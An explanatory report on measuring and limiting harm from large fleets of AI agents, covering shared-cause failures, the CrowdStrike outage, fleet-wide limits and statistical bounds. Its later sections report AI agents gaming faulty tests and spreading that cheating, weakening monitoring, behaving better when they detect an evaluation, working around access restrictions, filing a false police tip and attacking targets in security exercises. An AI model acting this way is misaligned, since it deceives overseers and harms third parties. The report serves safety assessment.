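Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates from 2025 figures that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI divided the amount of text GPT-5 produced in a day by the amount that would match one person's working day. A digital worker is therefore a quantity of output, and one fast instance might count as several. If each digital worker were one instance, a limit of 10⁻⁶ harmful events per instance-hour would allow about seven an hour, or from 0.4 to around 300 across the interval.

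Aircraft fleets grow much more slowly than AI deployments can. A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year need more than three years to accumulate a million flight hours. An operator could start ten thousand AI instances in an afternoon, and together they would accumulate a million instance-hours in just over four days. The operator could also replace the model in all of them overnight, so a version with no operating history may be running in all ten thousand instances on its first day.

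### One at a time or all together

Suppose each of 10,000 instances causes harm at an average rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If their failures are independent, the fleet causes an average of 0.01 harmful events an hour, and two would occur in the same hour about once every 2.3 years.

If every failure instead has a single cause that affects all the instances at once, the chance of any harm in a given hour is only 10⁻⁶, but when harm occurs, it occurs in all 10,000 instances. The expected number of harms is still 10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01 per hour. The rate for each instance is also the same, so neither a per-instance bound nor an expected count distinguishes the two cases.

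The variance does reveal it. With n instances and a small probability p of harm per instance in an hour,

variance if failures are independent ≈ np = 0.01

variance if all failures are shared ≈ n²p = 100

The standard deviation is 0.1 harms per hour in the first case and 10 in the second.

A limit on the probability of any harm would even favour the more dangerous fleet, the one whose failures share a cause. Over a year, that fleet has a 0.9% chance of causing harm, while the fleet with independent failures is practically certain to cause some. Yet a bank can correct one mistaken payment every four days, but might not survive 10,000 large ones in an hour. A hospital could treat an occasional patient who received the wrong dose, but not thousands at once.

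### The beta factor

Engineers call a cause that makes several components fail together a common cause. Part 6 of IEC 61508, which contains guidance on calculations, describes it with a single number, β. This is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that affect all the channels at once. If each channel fails at a total rate of L per hour, then

rate of separate failures = (1 − β) × L

rate of shared failures = β × L

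For hardware, β is typically a few per cent. Even that is enough to undermine redundancy. Suppose a safety function has n identical channels, any one of which is enough to prevent an accident, and technicians test them all every T hours. Ignoring repair times,

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)LT)ⁿ / (n + 1) + βLT/2

The first term is the chance that all the channels have failed separately, and the second is the chance of a shared failure. The table uses a fault rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test.

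| Channels | PFDavg if β = 0 | PFDavg if β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

With two channels, a β of 5% makes the function about nine times as likely to fail as it would be if the channels failed independently. A third channel then hardly helps, because the shared failures disable it too.

The basic model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), a handbook from the Norwegian petroleum industry, adds factors for how many channels there are and how many must work. A fleet model would need a similar refinement, since a fault may affect only the instances that work in one language or use one tool.

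The same split between separate and shared failures can describe the example fleet.

| β | Isolated harms | Events with 10,000 harms | Expected harms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One every 100 hours | None | 0.01 |
| 5% | One every 105 hours | One every 2,300 years | 0.01 |
| 100% | None | One every 114 years | 0.01 |

Redundant channels protect people as long as one of them works, so shared failures make accidents more frequent. With many AI instances, shared failures instead make harmful events rarer but much larger, because each instance can do harm by itself.

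### Aviation's rule for common causes

The FAA deals with common causes mainly by counting any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Since no single failure may cause a catastrophe, a manufacturer cannot rely on two hydraulic systems that one fire could destroy, however unlikely the fire. The same applies to a component and the safeguard meant to contain its failure.

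Manufacturers therefore have to look for anything the two might share. The FAA's examples include leaking fluids, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance. The agency accepts physical separation and isolation as ways to establish independence.

This rule concerns systems within one airplane, not the same fault in many airplanes. If it were applied to AI fleets, 10,000 copies of a model would count as one component until the developer showed otherwise. That would be a cautious starting point, and it would put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model.

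### Copies with identical weights

Hardware channels of the same design still differ in wear and manufacturing flaws. Copies of a model have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, so they all share the same mistakes from training. Their behaviour differs only because of their inputs, the surrounding software and chance variation in generating text. That variation may lead some copies to the right answer when a decision is a close call, but not when the model is confidently wrong.

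For such copies, β depends mainly on how similar their situations are. If 10,000 instances handle unrelated requests, a flaw may show up in one at a time, but it may show up in all of them within minutes if they all read the same misleading news report. An attacker who finds an input that works on one copy can send it to the rest.

Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show how alike copies can be. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their separate versions of the code identical names. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and run on different models, but still expects them to act more alike than people would.

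Instances that behave similarly can also cause harm together that no single instance would cause. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a system that could process only a limited number of jobs asked for a turn up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. A few requests from one agent would have been harmless, so a test of a single instance would miss this failure, and adding up per-instance probabilities would not account for it.

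An operator can reduce dependence by giving groups of instances different models, tools and sources of information. Suppose it divides the fleet into ten groups of 1,000, each with a different model, and each model has its own shared cause of failure at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The largest event then involves 1,000 harms instead of 10,000, but events happen ten times as often, so the expected number of harms stays the same. The operator must also evaluate ten models, and Li's experiments with network traffic suggest that different models may still fail on the same difficult inputs.

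### The CrowdStrike outage

A fault in ordinary software showed how quickly one mistake can reach many machines. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The corrected version came 78 minutes later, according to the file times in CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

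CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to one part of the software that supplied 20 inputs to another part written for 21. The mismatch had been there since a February release, but earlier updates accepted any value for the last input, so the software never tried to read it. The July update required a specific value, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The program that checked updates before release was also written for 21 inputs, so it did not catch the error.

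The outage looks minor when measured per device, because one crash per computer per year is about 10⁻⁴ per device-hour. If the 8.5 million crashes had been spread evenly over a year, there would have been about 970 an hour worldwide, and local staff could probably have dealt with them. Because they happened together, the number of connected computers took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

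CrowdStrike has since started releasing such updates in stages, sending each one to a small group of machines first and then extending or withdrawing it depending on the results. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates. If the first stage in July had covered 1% of the affected devices and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 devices would have crashed.

Staged release works only for faults that appear during the early stages. The mismatch caused no trouble when it first reached customers or during several later updates. An AI model could likewise behave well at every stage and then fail throughout the fleet when a new kind of request arrives, such as on the first day of a new tax rule.

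### Failures that spread

One instance's failure can also make others more likely to fail. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade getting around the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test required.

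When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly protected against this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

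Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters reached 30% after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%.

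The comparison between neighbours could partly reflect differences between networks, since some problems may make every agent more likely to cheat. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the shared record are stronger evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's.

The results do not give a rate for ordinary fleets, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and cheating on a test does not necessarily harm anyone. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

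Spreading failures differ from common causes because they raise the expected number of harms. Suppose each harmful failure leads to R further ones on average, each of which can lead to more. If R is below 1 and the fleet is large, then

total failures per initial failure = 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each failure directly causes an average of R others, an initial failure leads to an average of two failures in total, including itself, when R is 0.5, and ten when R is 0.9. With R at 0.9, the example fleet's rate would rise from 0.01 harms an hour to 0.1. If R is 1 or more, the failures can keep spreading until someone stops them or no susceptible instances remain. A per-instance rate measured in isolation misses these further failures. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work, which would make the measured rate more realistic for teams.

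### Three kinds of fleet limit

A regulator could limit the whole fleet's harm in a calendar year. The limit stays the same when the fleet grows, so each instance must become safer. The regulator also has to specify whether harms that occur together count as one event, as with an hourly limit on a fast controller's errors. The example fleet with one shared cause averages 0.009 events a year if 10,000 simultaneous harms count as one event, and 88 if each harm counts separately. With a limit of 0.1 harmful events a year, the fleet would pass easily under the first count and fail badly under the second.

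Another option is a per-instance limit that tightens as the fleet grows:

limit per instance-hour = hourly allowance for the fleet / number of instances

With an allowance of 0.01 harms an hour for the whole fleet, the limit for each instance is 10⁻⁶ harms an hour when 10,000 run at once and 10⁻⁷ when 100,000 do. A developer cannot make a model ten times safer as soon as demand rises tenfold, so in practice this rule caps the size of the fleet. A developer that has demonstrated a rate of 10⁻⁶ may run up to 10,000 instances. To run more, it needs a safer model or better evidence. An operator can apply the rule before harm occurs, whereas a breach of a yearly limit may become clear only after months. But if the allowance is an expected number of harms, the rule still treats isolated and simultaneous harms alike.

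A separate limit on simultaneous failures addresses that problem. For example, it might allow events in which more than 100 instances cause harm within the same hour at a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. The fleet with independent failures would easily meet this limit. With a β of 5%, the fleet's rate would be 50 times the limit, and with one shared cause it would be 1,000 times the limit. This limit doesn't cover isolated harms, so it has to be used with one of the others. It could also miss a failure that spreads through 10,000 instances over several weeks without affecting more than 100 in any hour.

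Events this rare can't be observed in any practical amount of time, but an operator can make some of them impossible. If all the instances share a rate limit of 100 payments an hour, at most 100 of them can make a harmful payment in that hour, provided the rate limit does not fail when the instances do.

### Many operators running one model

Suppose 100 companies each run 100 instances of the same model. At 10⁻⁶ harmful events per instance-hour, each company sees one about every 14 months and may treat it as an isolated accident. Only someone with data from all the companies can see that the 10,000 instances together cause one every 100 hours. If each company had its own limit on events involving more than 100 instances, none could breach it, even if all 10,000 instances failed together, because each company runs only 100.

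A developer that hosts its own model is the natural enforcer of a yearly fleet limit. It can count instance-hours, refuse new customers and withdraw a faulty version, though it still depends on its customers to report harm. Similarly, a company seeking FAA approval of an aircraft design must show that a catastrophic condition is not expected in any airplane covered by that approval, whichever airline flies it. But the FAA assesses each design separately, so no single total covers a flawed part that several designs share. The same problem arises with models that customers have adapted from the same original.

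A per-instance limit that tightens as more instances run also requires a central count, because each operator's limit depends on how many instances the others run. A hospital that has changed nothing could exceed its limit because a retailer has started 50,000 more instances. A developer or regulator could avoid this by giving each operator a fixed share of the allowance and letting operators trade their shares.

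Responsibility for simultaneous failures has to fall on whoever controls the shared cause. The developer controls the weights and the timing of updates, a cloud company controls the computers, and each operator controls its own instructions, tools and shared records. A regulator could require all of them to report incidents to one place, so that investigators could recognise when 100 apparently separate accidents were one failure.

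If customers download the weights and run the model on their own computers, the developer may not know how many instances exist and cannot switch them off. A regulator would then have to collect instance-hours and incident reports from the operators. A faulty update is less likely to reach all downloaded copies at once, because operators install new versions at different times. But a flaw already in the weights stays in each copy until the operator replaces that copy.

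## What evidence can support a bound in each unit

Whoever sets a limit also needs evidence that the system stays below it, and the simplest evidence is a long record without harm. If each of n independent trials has probability p of causing harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who sets this chance to 5% and solves for p gets

95% upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

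If a system completes n independent trials without causing harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability of harm per trial is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 harmless trials, the limit is one in 1,000, because a system with a higher probability of harm would complete that many harmless trials less than 5% of the time. If harm does occur, the numerator rises to about 4.7 after one event, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. A trial can be an action, a task or an episode, or an hour if the hazard rate is constant.

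### Thirty years in any unit

The table applies the rule to the example fleet, which has 10,000 instances and takes ten million actions an hour.

| Limit | Harm-free exposure needed | Time for the fleet | Harm the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ per action | 3 × 10⁹ actions | 300 hours | One event every 100 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ per task | 3 × 10⁹ tasks | 1.7 years | One every 7 months |
| 10⁻⁹ per instance-hour | 3 × 10⁹ instance-hours | 34 years | One every 11 years |
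| 10⁻⁹ per fleet-hour | 3 × 10⁹ fleet-hours | 342,000 years | One every 114,000 years |

A limit of 10⁻⁹ per action seems easy to support, since the fleet needs less than two weeks, but it is lenient because it allows a harmful event about every four days. In every row, the fleet has to run for three times the average interval the limit allows between harmful events.

Changing the unit therefore doesn't reduce the evidence needed for the fleet as a whole. To show that the fleet causes less than one harmful event every ten years, the operator needs about 30 harm-free years at the same scale. It can record these as 2.6 trillion actions, 2.6 billion instance-hours or 30 fleet-years. A smaller unit gives more trials, but the limit per trial must be lower by the same factor.

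A developer could shorten the test to a month by running 3.6 million instances, if it could find realistic work for all of them. It would have to restart the test after any change to the model that might affect its errors. Aircraft makers avoid such tests by calculating the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from component failure rates, which are high enough to measure, but a learned model has no comparable parts.

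The rule also requires independent trials. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials, for example when they share users, documents or earlier messages. A standard correction for groups of m trials with correlation r is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

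If the 2,000 responses come from 100 conversations of 20 responses each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each conversation, they provide about as much evidence as 190 independent trials. The upper limit then rises from 0.15% to roughly 1.6%. For a cause of failure that all instances share, an hour of running the whole fleet provides about as much evidence as an hour of running one instance, so extra copies don't shorten the test.

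### The classic case against testing

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached similar conclusions about the failure rates that flight-control software needs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, 10,000 computers running in parallel would average one failure every 114 years.

They also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate it. The last faults are the rarest, so there is little data in the range that matters. The second is to have several teams write separate versions of a program, then multiply the versions' failure probabilities. This assumes that the versions fail independently, and testing that assumption would take long enough to observe joint failures, which are as rare as the target. The same objection applies to multiplying an agent's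 error rate by its guardrail's.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a failure-free record implies about the future. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without a failure

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without harm has a 50% chance of running harm-free for the same length of time again, and a 9% chance of running harm-free for ten times that length. An assessor would need to see 99 harm-free years to be 99% confident that the next year will be harm-free. Littlewood and Strigini also considered development methods, experience with similar systems and mathematical proof, but did not think these could add enough evidence to support a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

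### Combining tests with prior evidence

The 50% figure depends on what the assessor believed before the test. A short program may have no relevant faults at all, and careful design and proof can justify some confidence in that. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, worked out how much this helps. Let q be the prior probability that the failure rate is zero, and let r be the failure rate otherwise. After t₀ hours without a failure,

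P(no failure in the next t hours) = [q + (1 − q)exp(−r(t₀ + t))] / [q + (1 − q)exp(−rt₀)]

The assessor doesn't know r, so they use the value that gives the system the lowest chance of lasting. With q at 90%, the system has at least a 97.4% chance of lasting as long again and at least a 92.7% chance of lasting ten times as long again. The chance never falls below 90%, however long the future period. Most of this confidence comes from q, so the result depends heavily on how well q is supported.

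For a large learned model, it is hard to defend any substantial q, since such models almost always misjudge some inputs. The approach suits simple safeguards better, such as a few lines of code that block payments to unknown accounts. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analysed a complex channel A backed up by a simple channel B that may be perfect:

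P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

The formula pessimistically assumes that if B is imperfect, it fails whenever A does. Suppose a learned guardrail (A) handles 30,000 test demands without a miss, which puts its miss probability below 10⁻⁴, and experts estimate a 1% chance that the simple payment check (B) has a fault. The combined limit is then 10⁻⁶ per demand. Showing this directly would take three million test demands without a miss.

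This 10⁻⁶ is an average that reflects the experts' uncertainty about whether the check has a fault. If it has none, it stops every dangerous payment it was built to stop. If it has one, every copy in the fleet has the same fault, and the true limit is only 10⁻⁴. An operator who needs protection against simultaneous failures should therefore consider the 1% chance of a fault as well as the 10⁻⁶ average.

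### Forecasting from the worst queries

Developers can also learn more from each trial. A language model generates text partly at random, so a query that received a harmless answer might have received a harmful one on another attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

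They begin by estimating the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability the model gives to a particular text. They convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the ten highest scores, they then fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score at least ψ) = aψ + b

The forecast for the worst of n queries is the score at which the line reaches a share of 1/n. This method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

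In effect, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast exponent is therefore about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.2%, and about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have found no harm.

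The researchers also use the elicitation probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment, treating the answers as independent. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. They also forecast the risk of a whole deployment, with up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts of this risk from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20.

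Some errors were far larger. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute difference was below 0.02, so many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, but harm bounds are often tiny too.

For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling full answers took a lot of compute. They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 sets of developer instructions. The forecast of the highest probability on these questions was off by 0.05 on average.

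The example fleet takes 8.8 × 10¹⁰ actions a year, 88 million times the 1,000 queries in the largest of these tests. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 5,000. The method also gives a best estimate with no confidence limit, so a developer who wanted a harm bound would have to add a margin for error. The experiments suggest that this margin should be several orders of magnitude.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

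Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost of measuring elicitation probabilities for full answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who simply repeats the query needs tens of thousands of answers for a decent estimate. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a version of the model that they have made unsafe, and correct for the difference. They create it by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, calculated from how these differ between safe and unsafe examples. Each harmful answer then receives a weight:

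weight = P(answer from the real model) / P(answer from the unsafe model)

The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the total number of sampled answers. If half the unsafe model's answers are harmful and the real model is 5,000 times less likely than the unsafe model to give each of them, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 10⁻⁴. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

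The experiments also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. In 10,000 attempts at each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

To get from single queries to a deployment, Angell and colleagues estimate F(τ), the share of queries whose probability of harm is at most some threshold τ. For n new queries from the same source,

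P(at least one query exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 0.1% of queries exceed the threshold, an operator has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one in 100 queries and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. The researchers used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test is much easier than Jones and colleagues' because the set being predicted was little more than twice the size of the set used to predict it. If the researchers split the requests by individual wording, as the description suggests, most requests appeared in both sets in different words.

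Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators often can't use it. It also relies on an AI judge to recognise harmful answers. The researchers tried it only on single answers from models that don't reason before they respond, whereas an agent's harmful action may depend on dozens of earlier steps and on how the outside world reacts to them. The paper describes how to extend the method to conversations with a simulated user, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

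### The operational profile

Both forecasting methods assume that the test queries come from the same source as real queries. Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs and conditions a system encounters in use its operational profile. A model's failure probability per demand depends on this profile, so it differs from user to user. Zhao argues that developers should state reliability for specified users and conditions.

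Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see a failure rate of 12.7%. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be 41.2%.

The profile also limits how far a harm-free record transfers. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 tasks at a bank without harm, which puts its limit at 10⁻⁴ per task. A law firm wants to use the same agent to review contracts, which made up 1% of the bank's tasks. Only 300 of the 30,000 harmless tasks are relevant to the firm, so its limit is 1%. More generally, if no input is more than k times as common in the new profile as in the old one,

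P(failure in the new profile) ≤ k × P(failure in the old profile)

Here k is 100. If the new user has inputs that the old user never had, no finite k exists and the old record supports no limit.

The profile also includes wording. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia. When they had another model rephrase the question, the estimate rose to 19%. A test that uses one standard wording per request can therefore miss nearly all of the risk. Using the worst wording instead exaggerates the risk unless users often phrase the request that way.

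Many evaluations don't try to match any profile. Zhao separates debug testing, which uses difficult cases to find faults, from acceptance testing, which imitates real use to estimate how often failures will occur. Adams's study of nine IBM software products found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that appears every five years. But in a fleet of 10,000 instances, a 5,000-year fault would appear about every six months.

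A larger test doesn't correct a wrong profile. Goldman and Tsotsos make this argument about image collections, whose creators usually decide how many pictures of each kind to include and then gather whatever is available. Extra images narrow the confidence interval around an error rate that may itself be wrong. They suggest that all the X-rays one hospital takes in a year would be closer to a random sample, but these represent only that hospital. An operator could similarly review a random sample of its agent's logs.

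Two collections of coding sessions show how much results can vary between groups of users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to look for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. It found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. If the 0.0% means no cases, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.08% per session for Transluce. The groups may also have used different models, so differences between the users may not explain the whole gap.

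Agents may also behave differently in a test than in an equivalent real situation. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in production when they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations, so these evaluations would overstate the real failure rate. Telling a model what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, while telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. A false description of what was measured moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. A model that correctly guesses the purpose of a test could therefore look safer than it is.

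Zhao gives an example of a claim that avoids most of these gaps. A company would accept a customer-support model only if the 95% upper limit on its serious failure rate is below 2.5% per billing dispute, for a stated group of customers, a fixed version of the service and a limited period. Testing 119 independent conversations drawn from real use would be enough if there were no failures. For a limit of 10⁻⁴ per conversation, the company would need about 30,000 such conversations.

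### Incident counts and their denominators

Records of real incidents are another source of evidence, but a rate needs a denominator as well as a count. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude models did things on real websites that Anthropic hadn't intended. Its summary groups them into four categories:

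- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. But each category on the list may contain one case or hundreds, so the list alone doesn't give a rate in any unit.

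The rate of harm in one of the cases could be calculated with several denominators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report's description of the task, which was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police form with an invented tip. If this happened once in 100,000 pages, of which 1,000 had a form and ten had a form for reporting crimes, the rate would be 0.001% per page, 0.1% per form and 10% per crime-reporting form. The rate per page would help someone who wanted to repeat the exercise, but a police department planning to use the model would need the rate per crime-reporting form.

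The count itself may be too low, since it includes only the cases that Anthropic has identified so far. Philadelphia's police complained that it took two months to detect and report the false tip. If reviewers notice only a share s of harmful events, the rule of three becomes

95% upper limit on p ≈ 3/(ns)

With half of all events going unnoticed, the limit doubles. If nobody knows s, a record without any detected harm doesn't support a limit.

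The more serious cybersecurity incidents do have a denominator. Anthropic's July review found three in 141,006 evaluation runs, a run count reported by Fortune (2026). That is one incident per 47,000 runs, with a 95% upper limit of about one in 18,000 if the incidents were independent. But the three incidents involved six runs, or one in 23,500, because Anthropic counts the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target as one incident. The July search also missed the runs that contained the fourth incident.

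Calculating a rate per instance-hour requires the total running time of all the runs Anthropic searched. The seven runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, but the harmless runs may have been much shorter. The six runs found in July would give a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per instance-hour if the average run took one hour, and about 4 × 10⁻⁶ if it took ten.

These averages also don't show how the model behaves in a kind of cybersecurity exercise that Anthropic had not tried before release, one that gives mixed signals about whether it is a simulation and has no solution within its permitted scope. When Anthropic later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well this exercise predicts real-world behaviour. Still, an operator who expects to give a model such tasks should plan around a figure like 80%, even though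 the model's average across all exercises is thousands of times lower.
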